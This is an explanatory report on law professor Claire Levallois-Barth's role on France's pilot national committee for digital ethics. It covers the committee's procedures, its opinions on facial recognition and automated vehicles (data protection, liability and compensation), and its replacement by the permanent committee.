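# Claire Levallois-Barth on France's pilot national committee for digital ethics (CNPEN)

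## The pilot committee's mandate and how it produced opinions

Claire Levallois-Barth, a professor of law at Télécom Paris who works on personal data, was one of the 27 members of the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), France's pilot national committee for digital ethics. The other members included computer scientists, doctors, lawyers, an economist, a member of parliament and the scientific director of Renault. The committee began work in December 2019 and advised on ethical questions in computing, from chatbots to facial recognition. It mainly produced non-binding opinions.

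### Origins and tasks

France has had a national ethics committee for the life sciences and health, the CCNE, since 1983. Computing had no equivalent. In 2010 two public research bodies, the CNRS and Inria, each studied what to do about this, and in 2012 researchers got a joint commission, the CERNA. Max Dauchet, who chaired the CERNA for six years, recalls its work in the pilot committee's book, *Pour une éthique du numérique* (edited by Germain, Kirchner and Tessier, 2022). He writes that he and his colleagues copied their mission from the CCNE and at first had great trouble producing opinions, because the subjects were less clearly defined and had a smaller audience than they do now.

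In 2018, a report on artificial intelligence by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani recommended a national committee for digital ethics. That September, the CCNE offered in its Opinion 129 to help set one up. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe accepted, and in a letter of 15 July 2019 he assigned the CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, to launch a pilot. The committee held its first plenary meeting at the CCNE's offices on 4 December 2019. Claude Kirchner, who directed it, had coordinated Inria's study nine years before. Five of the 27 members also sat on the CCNE, according to a CNPEN notice.

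The press release of 2 December 2019, which the committee later reprinted in its *Synthèse des contributions* (2020), set out three referrals, that is, questions from the government:

- On chatbots, the committee was to look at what happens to the data they collect and at their use to influence people.
- On automated vehicles, it was to examine the tension between automation and human control, and how manufacturer, insurer and user share responsibility. The Prime Minister wanted this work coordinated with Anne-Marie Idrac, who led the national strategy on automated road transport, as the committee recalls in *Ethical issues regarding "autonomous vehicles"*.
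- On medical diagnosis, it was to ask what a doctor risks by not following an algorithm's advice, and how to make such algorithms explainable to doctors and patients.

Besides answering these questions, the committee had to inform public debate and prepare the ground for a permanent body. Kirchner's team was due to report to the CCNE's president in early 2021, and the CCNE would then recommend what a permanent committee should look like. The pilot ran until May 2024, when a permanent committee succeeded it, as the CCNE (2024) announced. On their own initiative, the pilot's members signed a manifesto, available in English as the *Manifesto for digital ethics* (2023), calling for a permanent committee that would be independent, multidisciplinary and understandable to ordinary citizens.

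### Ethics, law and the data protection authority

In the manifesto, the members describe ethics as a continuing deliberation that brings conflicts between values into the open so that people can choose more clearly. The committee had distinguished ethics from law in a February 2020 presentation, writing that the two can lead to opposite views. Politicians make laws independently, and the committee's role was to give legislators and regulators an analysis of the values at stake. It thought this especially useful in computing because products reach millions of people before any legislator has reacted, and a technical standard that everyone already uses can determine the rule.

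The CNIL, France's data protection authority, applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. It can inspect organisations, order them to change what they do and fine them. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that police services had used video-analysis software from the company BriefCam. The CNIL opened an inspection of the Interior Ministry's use of the software and issued a decision a year later (CNIL, 2024). The pilot committee could have written an opinion about such software, but it had no power to inspect anyone.

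An exchange from March 2022 shows how the two bodies dealt with each other. The CNIL had drafted a position on "smart" or "augmented" cameras in public places and invited comments. Most of the committee's reply, *Projet de position relative aux conditions de déploiement des caméras dites « intelligentes »* (2022), concerned wording. The committee objected that cameras are not intelligent and that, if anything is augmented, it is the human operator's skill, so the CNIL should speak of "automated video analysis systems". It also doubted that the CNIL could sensibly leave biometric recognition out of the text, since the same equipment can do that too. In the part on when such systems would be legal, the committee expressly left the detail of the measures to the CNIL.

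Several terms from data protection law recur in the committee's work. *Personal data* means any information about an identified or identifiable person, which can include a location trace as well as a name. *Consent* is one of several legal grounds for processing such data. It is valid only if people give it freely, for a specific use, after being clearly informed, and by an unambiguous act, and they may withdraw it. *Purpose limitation* requires an organisation to state why it collects data and not to reuse them for an incompatible purpose. *Data minimisation* means processing only the data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the stated purpose. *Proportionality* means that a measure fits its aim. Opinion 8, *Ethical issues of facial, posture and behavioural recognition technologies* (2023), tests this by asking whether the measure can achieve the aim and whether the aim requires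 it. A legal column in DigitalMag (2019) gives an example in which the CNIL objected to facial recognition at an entrance because a badge check would do the same job with less intrusion.

### From a question to a published opinion

According to the CNPEN (2022), the committee considered questions that others referred to it and questions it took up itself, which it called self-referrals. In the first months, the referrals came from the Prime Minister and from ministers. A working group, sometimes with outside experts, then held hearings and wrote a draft. The committee also consulted the public on some subjects; the chatbot group, for example, took contributions from July to the end of October 2020. The full membership met every month to debate drafts, and an opinion became the committee's own when the plenary adopted it. For urgent matters, the committee used shorter formats, communiqués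 and "watch bulletins", and it relied on them heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic.

All this follows the CCNE closely. The one visible difference is that CCNE drafts go through a smaller "technical section" before they reach the plenary (CCNE, 2022), while the pilot's one-page account mentions no such stage. The CCNE's legal rules, in a 2005 version that the Paris hospital group AP-HP reproduces in *Comité consultatif national d'éthique pour les sciences de la vie*, also provide for closed sessions and a quorum of half the members. The pilot probably worked in much the same way, since the government told it to follow the CCNE's model, but nothing shows that these rules formally applied to it.

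The plenary debated and adopted the whole text of each opinion. An opinion lists its working group and its rapporteurs, the members who led the drafting, but nobody signs a particular passage, so a single member's influence is hard to trace.

### Opinion 8 as an example

Opinion 8, on recognising people by their face, posture or behaviour, went through all of these stages. It started as a self-referral dated 2 April 2021. The rapporteurs were Karine Dognin-Sauze, a former member of the National Digital Council, and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist. They feared that a growing sense of insecurity would tempt people to believe that technology held all the answers, and that this would lead to constant surveillance of the whole population.

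They split the field into three uses. *Authentication* checks that a person is who they claim to be, such as when a phone compares its owner's face with a stored image. *Identification* picks one person out of many, for example in footage from a street camera. *Categorisation* sorts people into classes by age, emotion or supposed ethnic origin. The committee meant to finish by the end of 2021 but took almost two years longer.

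The working group had eight members, not including Levallois-Barth, and heard 21 people. Sixteen of them worked for technology companies, for transport operators such as the railway company SNCF and Lyon airport, for the city of Nice or for the Interior Ministry. Two came from the World Economic Forum. Only three came from organisations that defend rights: one from the Defender of Rights, a public ombudsman, and two from La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association. The list is fairly lopsided, although the people who build and run these systems are also the ones who know how they work. The group heard nobody from the CNIL, even though the committee built its approach on a 2019 CNIL report.

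The public consultation drew 239 contributions. The questionnaire mixed general questions with short scenarios, such as a supermarket with a long queue at the ordinary checkout and none at the one with payment by facial recognition, or a streaming service that costs half as much for viewers who let it read their emotions to target advertisements. Most respondents did not use facial recognition or did not want to. They were more willing to accept it for a short time, or at a border, than in a shop, and a majority found it unacceptable to sort people by supposed ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, union membership or sexual orientation.

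On regulation, the CNPEN reports that most respondents wanted neither a ban nor a moratorium. The question came in an optional second part and offered seven statements to choose from, so the result may mean only that fewer than half picked the ones in favour of a ban. The committee's summary also gives hardly any figures, mostly using words like "most", "many" and "several". The 239 respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample of the French public.

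Some replies criticised the committee itself. Several contributors suspected that the exercise was meant to legitimise the technology. One complained of "completely trivial examples", another that the committee was using convenience to force consent, and a third that a question was worded to invite approval. Others objected to the vocabulary, pointing out that police officers, not the systems, provide security and that a "suspect" is not a culprit. One contributor rewrote a question about social networks that use face recognition to catch identity theft, arguing that the platforms' real motive was probably to map who knows whom.

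The committee answered the factual points. It told a respondent who wanted a right to withdraw one's data that the GDPR already provides for erasure, and told those who said that masks defeat the systems that current algorithms cope with them. It also reminded phone owners that they could use a password instead of their face. When accused of legitimising the technology, it conceded that its wording had sometimes caused confusion and quoted the complaints, but did not answer them directly. It came closest to a reply in the foreword, which says that the opinion "aims to enlighten, not judge". The committee seemed more sympathetic to the complaints about vocabulary, since it recommended that legislators and the media use accurate terms.

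The plenary adopted the opinion on 20 November 2023. The English version describes the vote as unanimous "by the members", while the French original, *Enjeux éthiques des technologies de reconnaissance faciale, posturale et comportementale* (2023), specifies "unanimity of the members present". The opinion lists Levallois-Barth as a member of the committee but does not record who attended that day, so it does not establish that she voted for it. The CNPEN (2024) published the opinion on 29 January 2024, presenting it and its 19 recommendations to the press.

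Each recommendation names its audience, such as operators, scientists or legislators. Under the recommendations, anyone who wants to install a system should state its purpose and show that it is useful for that purpose. Trials need a written protocol and an independent audit, and nobody should call an ordinary deployment an "experiment". Travellers and shoppers who prefer not to show their face must still have another option that takes no longer.

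None of the 19 recommendations calls for a general ban on facial recognition, mainly because the committee thought its uses differ too much for one verdict. Unlocking a phone, measuring a patient's pain and searching a crowd have little in common beyond the technique. The committee wanted each use examined separately, starting with its purpose and comparing the system with other ways of achieving it. For example, the organisers of the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 used facial recognition to let athletes and staff through doors, and the committee doubted that this was any more useful than an ordinary magnetic card.

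The committee also argued that research on recognising faces serves to recognise objects and scenes too, so a moratorium on it would do damage elsewhere. This is a sound argument against halting research, but it does not apply to a ban on *deploying* such systems in the street, which was the question under debate at the time. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed to prohibit police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with some exceptions. Against such a ban the committee had only its case-by-case argument, and it had pointed out a weakness in that approach in its own chapter on consent. People walking past a street camera often cannot consent in any meaningful way. For them the committee asked for a notice, which informs them but gives them no choice.

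The committee did single out two uses as "inherently problematic": inferring sensitive traits such as sexual orientation or political opinion, and reading emotions, especially in recruitment and in court. It also noted that there is no evidence that sexual, religious or political orientation shows in a person's face or behaviour. Given these conclusions, it could have recommended prohibiting at least these two uses, but it did not.

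## Levallois-Barth's seat, her working groups and the end of the pilot

Levallois-Barth was not in the working group for Opinion 8, or in most of the other groups whose member lists are public. The CNPEN's 2020 collection of texts does list her among the committee's 27 members. She also appears on the CNPEN's later web page of member profiles, which has 26 names because it omits the CCNE's president, Delfraissy.

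The members were volunteers. The pilot was meant to last 18 months but ran for four and a half years with almost the same people, as its director, Claude Kirchner, recalls in the CCNE's *Rapport d’activité* for 2023 and 2024. He thanks "a large majority" for staying strongly involved until the end, which suggests that a few did not, though he names nobody.

### A specialist in personal data

The CNPEN describes her in its profile as Professor of Law at Télécom Paris, an engineering school in the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, and coordinator of the chair on Values and Policies of Personal Information (VP-IP). It adds that she was an associate editor of the journal *Annals of Telecommunications*. She also sat on the scientific committee of the International Cybersecurity Forum and on a panel of data privacy experts at the insurer AXA.

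The VP-IP chair is a research programme, not a professorship. Institut Mines-Télécom, a group of engineering schools that includes Télécom Paris, created it in 2013. The programme draws on several disciplines to study the values at stake in personal information and the policies that govern it. Such programmes often have outside sponsors, but neither of Levallois-Barth's two official profiles lists any for this one.

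According to the other profile, from the Chaire C3S, a research chair on connected cars, her work is mainly about how the protection of fundamental rights changes in a digital age. She concentrates on data protection, especially for very large datasets and everyday objects that send data over a network, and on whether certification can give people grounds for trust. She is the chair's contact for its research theme on personal data and connected vehicles. That role makes her an obvious choice for the pilot's group on automated vehicles, though neither profile connects the role to the group.

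The pilot committee's profile lists Levallois-Barth as "Professor of Law", while the Chaire C3S profile lists her as "lecturer in law". The difference could matter because in France a professor ranks above a *maître de conférences*, a tenured post often translated as "lecturer". The two pages may date from different years, or two translators may have made different choices, but the pages don't show which explanation is right.

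Levallois-Barth was one of five members with legal training. Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, works on AI regulation and international data transfers. Célia Zolynski, a professor of private law at the Sorbonne, also sat on a CNIL committee on future issues. Christophe Lazaro, of UCLouvain in Belgium, has a doctorate in law and studies how prosthetics, robots and AI affect people. Caroline Martin spent nearly twenty years in the administrative courts before joining the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

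Gwendal Le Grand is a computer scientist who had also worked in data protection regulation, first as deputy secretary general of the CNIL and then for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. At least four members, including Levallois-Barth, could therefore have written competently about the GDPR, so a passage on consent or data minimisation in one of the committee's texts is weak evidence that she wrote it.

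### Which groups she joined

The pilot adopted nine opinions and, during the pandemic, three watch bulletins. The CNPEN's 2020 collection contains the rosters for the bulletins and Opinion 1. The roster for Opinion 5 is in an annex to the CCNE and CNPEN's *Plateformes de données de santé* (2023).

| Text | Date | Levallois-Barth in the working group? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulletin 1: digital tools for solidarity and for tracking people during Covid-19 | April 2020 | No |
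| Opinion 1: contact tracing and other tools for leaving lockdown | May 2020 | No |
| Bulletin 2: disinformation | July 2020 | No |
| Bulletin 3: telemedicine | July 2020 | No |
| Opinion 2: automated vehicles | 2021 | Yes |
| Opinion 3: chatbots | 2021 | Unknown |
| Opinion 4: AI in medical diagnosis | November 2022 | Unknown |
| Opinion 5: health data platforms | February 2023 | No |
| Opinion 6: changes of name in scientific documents | June 2023 | Unknown |
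| Opinion 7: generative AI | June 2023 | Unknown |
| Opinion 8: facial, posture and behavioural recognition | November 2023 | No |
| Opinion 9: the metaverse | February 2024 | Unknown |

Levallois-Barth helped to prepare one of the seven texts that have a list of working-group members. Five other texts have no such list, but the CCNE names the rapporteurs for three of them: Éric Germain and Catherine Tessier for Opinion 6; Raja Chatila, Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum for Opinion 7; and Serena Villata, Célia Zolynski and Pascal Guitton for Opinion 9. She was not a rapporteur for any of these three, but she could still have been an ordinary member of their working groups.

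The collection also has no roster for the committee's group on European and international relations, a gap not listed in the table. That group prepared the committee's June 2020 reply to a European Commission consultation on artificial intelligence. The roster would be useful because part of the reply is about who should pay when an AI system causes harm, which is also a central question for automated vehicles.

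Her most surprising absence is from Opinion 1. The ministers for health and for digital affairs had asked about digital tools for leaving lockdown, including phone apps that warn people who have been near an infected person. The roster lists 21 of the 27 members, but not Levallois-Barth or Le Grand. Yet much of the opinion is about data protection. For example, the group pointed out that replacing names with pseudonyms does not make health data anonymous. Anyone with another database that contains the names may be able to match the records, so the GDPR still applies. Christakis, Martin, Zolynski and several computer scientists were in the group, and any of them could have supplied this point.

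Opinion 5 is a similar case. Its group had 13 members, six of them from the pilot. Levallois-Barth was not in the group, and Martin was the only one of those six with a legal background. Yet one annex examines a question in Levallois-Barth's field, whether the United States could obtain French patients' data from Microsoft, which stored the data of the national health platform in the Netherlands. In October 2020 a judge at the Conseil d'État found that the contract, which barred transfers outside the EU, did not exclude all risk, because American authorities might still ask Microsoft for the data under US surveillance law. He declined to suspend the platform but required further precautions under the CNIL's supervision.

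Her absence need not mean much. According to the CCNE, the joint groups for Opinions 4 and 5 consisted of volunteers from the two committees, so a member who is not listed may have been busy or have preferred another subject.

A roster shows that someone belonged to a group, but not how many hearings she attended or which sentences she wrote. Other people also wrote alongside the members. The group for Opinion 5 had three staff drafters and two interns, and from September 2022 the pilot employed a full-time drafter.

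Members outside a group could also influence a text, since the plenary debated every draft, but even less is recorded about this. On 8 July 2020 the plenary approved the bulletin on disinformation by 16 votes to one, with two abstentions, and the one on telemedicine by 14 votes to none, also with two abstentions. At least eight of the 27 members therefore took no part in the disinformation vote, and at least eleven took no part in the telemedicine vote. The committee did not name the voters, so it is unknown whether Levallois-Barth was present or how she voted.

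### From the pilot to the permanent committee

The pilot ended with Decree 2024-463 of 23 May 2024, in which the Prime Minister created the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN). The CCNE reports that the government set up the new committee for five years, although people involved had long spoken of a permanent one.

Its work is much the same as the pilot's. It studies the effects of digital technology on society, the economy, the environment, education and individuals, and it writes opinions, organises public debates and takes part in international discussions. More people and institutions can now put questions to it. According to the CCNEN's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), they include the President of the Republic, members of the government, universities and officially recognised charitable foundations. It can also choose its own subjects.

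Unlike the pilot, the new committee is formally separate from the CCNE. In a press release of 27 May 2024, the CCNE presented it as an independent institution and called the change a major development. The two remain close in practice because the CCNE still handles the new committee's administration and finances.

The rules for choosing members changed more than the tasks did. The CCNE had put the pilot together. The permanent committee has a president, whom the President of the Republic appoints, and 20 other members, with equal numbers of men and women. Each of the 20 seats belongs to a particular institution:

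- Ministers propose seven members.
- Research and higher education bodies propose six.
- The CCNE, the CNIL and the National Digital Council propose one each.
- The Economic, Social and Environmental Council and the Defender of Rights each propose one person from civil society.
- The Conseil d'État and the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, appoint one each.

Terms last three years, and a member can serve two. The pilot's members had asked in their manifesto for an independent successor. These rules only partly provide one, because ministers choose the candidates for about a third of the seats. But members are unpaid, and the committee insists that they act independently of whoever proposed them.

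At the end of 2024 the committee still had neither a president nor members, and Delfraissy wrote in the CCNE's report that filling the seats was now urgent. On 26 February 2025 the CCNEN announced in *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025) that President Emmanuel Macron had chosen Kirchner. The choice favoured continuity, since Kirchner had directed the pilot from the start and had previously chaired both the CERNA and Inria's ethics committee.

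The other seats stayed empty for longer. A budget annex on the website of the Assemblée nationale lists the committee with 21 members, who were still being appointed, apart from the president. Prime Minister François Bayrou completed the list in the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (2025), more than fifteen months after the committee's creation. A member who joined that September and served two full terms would stay until 2031, but the committee's five years end in 2029 unless the government extends them.

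Six of the 20 members came from the pilot. Ministers proposed five of them: Chatila, Germain, Grinbaum, Tessier (whose name the decree misspells) and Zolynski. The National Digital Council proposed Villata. With Kirchner, that makes seven of the original 27.

Levallois-Barth is not on the list. Neither the decree nor the committee's press release, the CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025), explains why any former member is missing. She is one of 20 former members, out of 27, who did not return. Only one of the pilot's five lawyers, Zolynski, returned, and Le Grand is also absent. All six returning members had been rapporteurs for at least one of the pilot's texts, which may have made them better known to the ministries. But Devillers, Ganascia and Dognin-Sauze had also been rapporteurs and did not return.

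The committee kept its legal expertise. Besides Zolynski, it has Jean-Luc Sauron of the Conseil d'État, Sandrine Zientara of the Cour de cassation, the magistrate Yannick Meneceur, and Marianne Tordeux-Bitker, who trained as a lawyer. For data protection, the CNIL proposed one of its own members, the computer scientist Fabien Tarissan. Levallois-Barth's school still has a link to the committee through Ons Jelassi, the director of Télécom Paris Executive Education.

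In February 2026 the CCNE (2026) issued a declaration on young people and social media. The press release ends with notices about both committees, so they may have written the declaration together. *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (CCNE and CCNEN, 2026), the permanent committee's first numbered opinion, followed on 7 April. It concerns devices that record and use brain signals, often with AI, and the two committees consider regulation essential. They numbered it 10 in the digital series, continuing from the pilot's nine. Its working group was formed in June 2024, when the permanent committee existed in law but had no members, so the first people to represent the digital side had presumably served on the pilot.

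## The opinion on automated vehicles: data protection and liability

Opinion 2 is the pilot committee's only text whose roster includes Levallois-Barth. The members present at the plenary of 7 April 2021 unanimously adopted the opinion, *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), and the CNPEN published it on 20 May. It covers road vehicles in which sensors and computers replace the driver, which excludes cars with only cruise control or parking aids, since a person still drives them. At the time, hardly any vehicles without a human driver were on sale. The committee also noted that companies did not disclose the limits of their systems, which made independent assessment difficult.

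### The working group and its hearings

The group started work in December 2019 under two rapporteurs, Raja Chatila and Catherine Tessier. According to the VP-IP Chair's *Conference Autonomous vehicles* (2021), Chatila works on robotics and AI at Sorbonne University, and Tessier studies the ethics of robots at the aerospace laboratory ONERA. The other members were Alexei Grinbaum, Levallois-Barth, Caroline Martin and Jérôme Perrin, Renault's scientific director. An official from the transport directorate of the Ministry for the Ecological Transition and Julien Chiaroni, who ran a state programme on making AI reliable, took part as guests.

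The group heard 13 people from ten organisations. Five worked for manufacturers (PSA, Renault, Alstom and the shuttle maker Navya), four for the transport operators RATP, Keolis and Transdev, three for the metropolitan authorities of Lyon and Rouen, and one for the ministry that had a guest seat. None came from the CNIL or a privacy association, but the group did read two earlier reports that deal with data protection, one by a German ethics commission and one by experts advising the European Commission. It heard no insurer and no association of road victims, although much of its legal annex is about who should compensate victims.

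### The 19 recommendations

The committee asked public authorities to replace the term "autonomous vehicle" with "vehicle with automated driving". For safety, it wanted realistic simulations and large trials, strict approval rules for critical functions, protection against hacking, and a study of whether these vehicles should carry a visible sign. Remote operators of shared vehicles should be able to take control at any time, as far as feasible, and passengers should be able to contact them. Owners of private vehicles should always have a manual mode, receive training for their licence, and be able to choose only certified driving styles. Two recommendations, P11 and P12, concern personal freedoms. The last seven, which are social and environmental, include local consultations before the vehicles arrive, fair investment in roadside equipment, help for passengers who cannot manage alone, planning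 for the effect on jobs, and an environmental approval that covers the infrastructure as well as the car.

The committee made no recommendation on whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid an accident. It regarded this as a thought experiment about human morality that leaves out what matters on a real road, such as uncertain sensor data and the time left before the collision. In its view, a programmed car is not a moral agent and does not "decide to kill" anyone. It listed five possible responses: keeping the vehicles out of certain areas, giving them separate lanes, making their behaviour random, writing explicit rules into legislation, or giving unavoidable accidents no special treatment in the software. But it accepted that someone has to define the car's reaction in advance. The manufacturer will do so if legislators set no rule.

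The committee had less success with vocabulary. It objected to the official French phrase *délégation de conduite* ("delegation of driving"), because delegating means giving decisions, and some of the responsibility for them, to another person. One week after the plenary vote, the government used the phrase in the title of its new rules on criminal liability. The opinion had not yet been published, but the ministry had a seat in the group.

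### Data about users and passers-by

An automated vehicle has to monitor its surroundings constantly. Its sensors register other cars, pedestrians and houses, its software interprets the scene, and the vehicle exchanges information with roadside equipment about traffic and nearby vehicles. It also collects data about the people inside.

The committee saw two conflicts in the use of automated vehicles. Passengers exercise their freedom of movement, but the trip exposes people who had no say in it to recording. Passengers must also give up some of their own data to use the vehicle. The committee also mentioned the freedoms of assembly, demonstration and expression. For example, a car that drives past a march may film the people taking part.

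The committee worried most about the accumulation of equipment. A crash recorder and a camera that detects pedestrians each have a reasonable purpose, but together they could lead by small steps to general and permanent surveillance. The committee suggested a law specific to automated vehicles, and research on how people behave when they know the car is recording them.

After this warning, P11 is surprisingly mild. The committee asked only for a study of "mechanisms" for managing and protecting personal data, such as informing everyone concerned, anonymising the data and setting a deadline for deletion. It added that the study should consider transfers outside Europe. It did not say who should carry out the study, although it had addressed P1 to public authorities and P2 to manufacturers. P11 also sets no testable standard for vehicles, such as a maximum number of days for keeping images.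 The GDPR already obliged companies to inform people, limit storage and protect data sent abroad. Oddly, the opinion never names the GDPR and only links to the European Data Protection Board in a footnote.

Under P12, which is much firmer, nobody should lock or move the vehicle against the user's wishes, except at the request of public authorities, within a precise legal framework and for defined purposes. A lender could therefore not immobilise the car of a customer who is behind with payments. The committee did not discuss cases where the customer had agreed to immobilisation in the contract.

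### Criminal liability and access to the data

Article L121-1 of the Highway Code (Legifrance, *Code de la route*, 2022) makes drivers criminally liable for offences they commit while driving. In Annex 1, the group explained how France had begun to adapt this rule to self-driving cars.

Parliament first addressed trials, in the PACTE law of May 2019, a broad statute on business growth. The law moved criminal liability from the driver to the holder of the trial permit while the system is switched on and working. The driver becomes liable again if the system signals for a takeover and the time allowed in the permit runs out, or if the driver ignores the fact that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

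The government issued Ordinance 2021-443 on 14 April 2021 for approved vehicles on ordinary roads. (An ordinance is a text that the government issues, with parliament's permission, on a matter normally reserved for parliament.) The driver is not liable while the system is active and working within its conditions of use. The group wrote that the manufacturer is then presumed liable but may rebut the presumption. Drivers are liable for what happens after they voluntarily take back control. They are also liable if they have not taken over by the end of the handover period or if they disobey the police. For shuttles without a driver on board, the organiser or operator of the service is liable, and remote operators are liable for their own errors.

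The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Ordinance n° 2021-443* (2021) describes the handover in more detail. The system signals when it is able to drive, and the driver decides whether to switch it on. If it malfunctions, or if its conditions of use will soon no longer be met, it must alert the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, or if the failure is serious, it must bring the vehicle to safety. Manufacturers define the conditions of use, which gives them some influence over their own liability, because narrower conditions require the driver to take over sooner.

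A second ordinance of the same day, 2021-442, opened vehicle data to other parties. The government's ratification bill (Sénat, *Projet de loi ratifiant diverses ordonnances*, 2021) lists who may use which data. Road managers, police and fire services may use data that reveal accidents and dangerous conditions; the group described these data as anonymised. Manufacturers may use vehicle data to make their automated systems safer, and approval bodies may use them to build test scenarios. Technical investigators and the insurers of vehicles in an accident may see the record of whether the car or the driver was in control.

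According to the group, the government did not need to ask for consent because specific legal texts cover each purpose, such as public security or the detection of offences. This is consistent with the GDPR and practical, since a driver at fault would have reason to refuse access to the record. But the group expected drivers to feel watched, so it wanted sale and rental contracts to set out very precisely how companies process the data. Such contracts would protect buyers and renters, but not passengers and pedestrians, who don't sign them.

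### Compensation under the 1985 law

Compensation for victims is a separate question from criminal liability. In France, road accident victims normally claim under the Badinter law of 5 July 1985, from the driver or the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, and largely without having to prove fault. Insurance is compulsory. The group thought these rules worked well enough for trials of automated vehicles, where the permit holder is also the keeper, though no court had yet ruled on the point.

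For privately owned cars, the group found the law unsatisfactory. The owner's insurer might have to pay even when the software was driving and the owner was doing nothing wrong, and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer under the rules on defective products. Alternatively, the manufacturer could be automatically liable whenever the system is on, which raises the question of whether the supplier of the automation technology or the company transmitting the location data should pay as well. The group also considered a guarantee fund financed by the companies that build the vehicle. It expected the first solution to prevail, with the insurer paying the victim and then pursuing whoever it holds responsible, because victims need a simple procedure.

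The plenary adopted the opinion on 7 April, but the annex discusses two ordinances of 14 April, so someone must have revised the annex before publication in May. In one paragraph, texts "should" still follow under the 2019 mobility law, while the next paragraph describes texts already issued under it. Further on, the annex dates the data ordinance to 21 April. The members may have known the government's drafts, but they cannot have debated these passages as published.

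### An example: a crash with the automation on

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway when it runs into the car in front and injures the other driver.

If the system has not issued a takeover request, the person behind the wheel is not criminally liable, and the manufacturer is presumed liable. The same applies during the handover period, as long as the driver has not yet taken control. A driver who takes control during that period and then brakes too late is liable for that mistake. Once the period has ended without a response, the driver is liable for not having taken over. However, the system should by then be bringing the car to safety. If it causes the crash while doing so, the driver and the manufacturer may both be at fault, and the annex does not cover this case.

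The phase matters much less to the injured person, who can claim under the 1985 law in all three. The insurer and the manufacturer resolve any dispute over who was driving afterwards.

That dispute may depend on what happened within a few seconds, so the recordings are important. The group described two devices. One stores what the driver and the automated system did at the time of the accident. It was not yet compulsory in the EU in 2021, but the group expected it to become compulsory. The other is a general event recorder, which a European regulation of November 2019 makes mandatory.

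Police officers may read the data on who was in control to classify an offence, and insurers and technical investigators may read them after an accident. If the police find an offence, the manufacturer and the holder of the registration certificate also get access. According to the ministry's summary, people can contest a fine with a document showing that the system was on. These lists do not include the injured person or a driver who had borrowed the car, although that driver may need the record most. Both would presumably have to get it through an insurer or a court.

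P11 would change very little here. It does not affect who is liable or who may read the record. The record itself cannot usefully be anonymised, because it has to show who was controlling a particular car. A deadline for deletion, especially for images of bystanders, and a rule against storing them abroad without safeguards would help, but P11 only recommends studying such measures.

### Comparison with Levallois-Barth's own work

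In April 2020, while the group was at work, Levallois-Barth and Jonathan Keller, a research engineer in law, published a critical article on the draft European guidelines for connected vehicles, according to i3 (2021), a French research institute. Their main study, *Analyse d’Impact relative à la Protection des Données* (Levallois-Barth and Keller, 2021), appeared seven months after the opinion. It examined the impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before certain kinds of data processing. They did this work at a research chair that Télécom Paris had founded with Nokia, Renault, Valeo and Wavestone, and designed the case study with the industrial partners.

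The case study is an imaginary in-car app called Biomem, which recognises passengers by their faces and opens their video subscriptions. If the driver switches on location tracking, the app also auctions location data to advertisers, who can place advertisements along the route. The two researchers considered three versions, in which the app comes from an independent company, the car manufacturer or the video service. Legal responsibility depends on who provides the app. The manufacturer is responsible for the location data if the app is its own; otherwise it only supplies technology, which it has to keep secure.

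They then tried four impact assessment methods on the app, two French, one German and one American. In a summary with the same title, Levallois-Barth and Keller (2022) concluded that none was sufficient, mainly because nobody had defined how to measure the likelihood and severity of a risk to someone's rights. They recommended a combination, with the CNIL's method for simple cases and PRIAM, from researchers at Inria, for cases with many companies, though they found PRIAM very laborious. They also wanted companies to judge risks from the standpoint of the people concerned as well as their own.

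All this is far more specific than P11. The study ties each duty to a company and a stage of the work, while the opinion does not mention impact assessments. P11 also leaves out problems that the European Data Protection Board had identified for connected cars. According to Institut Mines-Télécom's *Analyse d’Impact relative à la Protection des Données* (2021), these included poor-quality consent and excessive data collection.

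Levallois-Barth and Keller wrote of the fear of a "digital panopticon" that arises without drivers, or even manufacturers, knowing about it. The one clear resemblance in the opinion is the committee's warning about gradual surveillance, and she may well have contributed to that passage. But the German commission had already raised the risk of general surveillance in 2017, and the group cited its report. Annex 1 is even harder to attribute, because it is mostly about crashes and criminal law, while her study deals with harm from the misuse of data. The group included another lawyer, Martin, and the ministry's official presumably knew the ordinances. No passage can safely be credited to Levallois-Barth alone.

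### The law in 2026

The CNIL has since done much of what P11 proposed studying, for location data. Its *Utilisation des données de localisation des véhicules connectés* (2026), a recommendation of 30 June, is for manufacturers, rental companies and firms that handle vehicle data. They may comply with the law in ways other than those recommended, but must be able to justify their choice. The recommendation covers private owners and renters, but not employees in company cars.

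The CNIL treats a connected car much like a smartphone. A company that wants to read the car's location needs the user's consent, unless the data are strictly necessary for a service the user has expressly requested, or serve only to carry a communication. Refusing consent must be as easy as giving it. Companies that obtained data by consent for one purpose need fresh consent for another, unless a law authorises the new use for certain public objectives. As good practice, the CNIL encourages a mode that turns off all optional connected services.

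Some of its examples are strict. A rental company may not use its own "legitimate interest" as a basis for tracking all its cars just in case a customer wants to contest a traffic fine. An insurer probably can't use that basis for tracking to fight fraud in general, because location data would expose only a few kinds of fraud and the tracking would cover everyone.

The CNIL is more lenient about passengers. Manufacturers and rental companies need not identify people with whom they have no relationship, and the CNIL will not blame them for failing in their duties towards passengers they can't reasonably know about. This is reasonable, because identifying everyone on board would require collecting more data, but it means that P11's aim of informing "all" the people concerned still cannot be met. The recommendation is about location, so it does not settle what a car's cameras may record about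 pedestrians.

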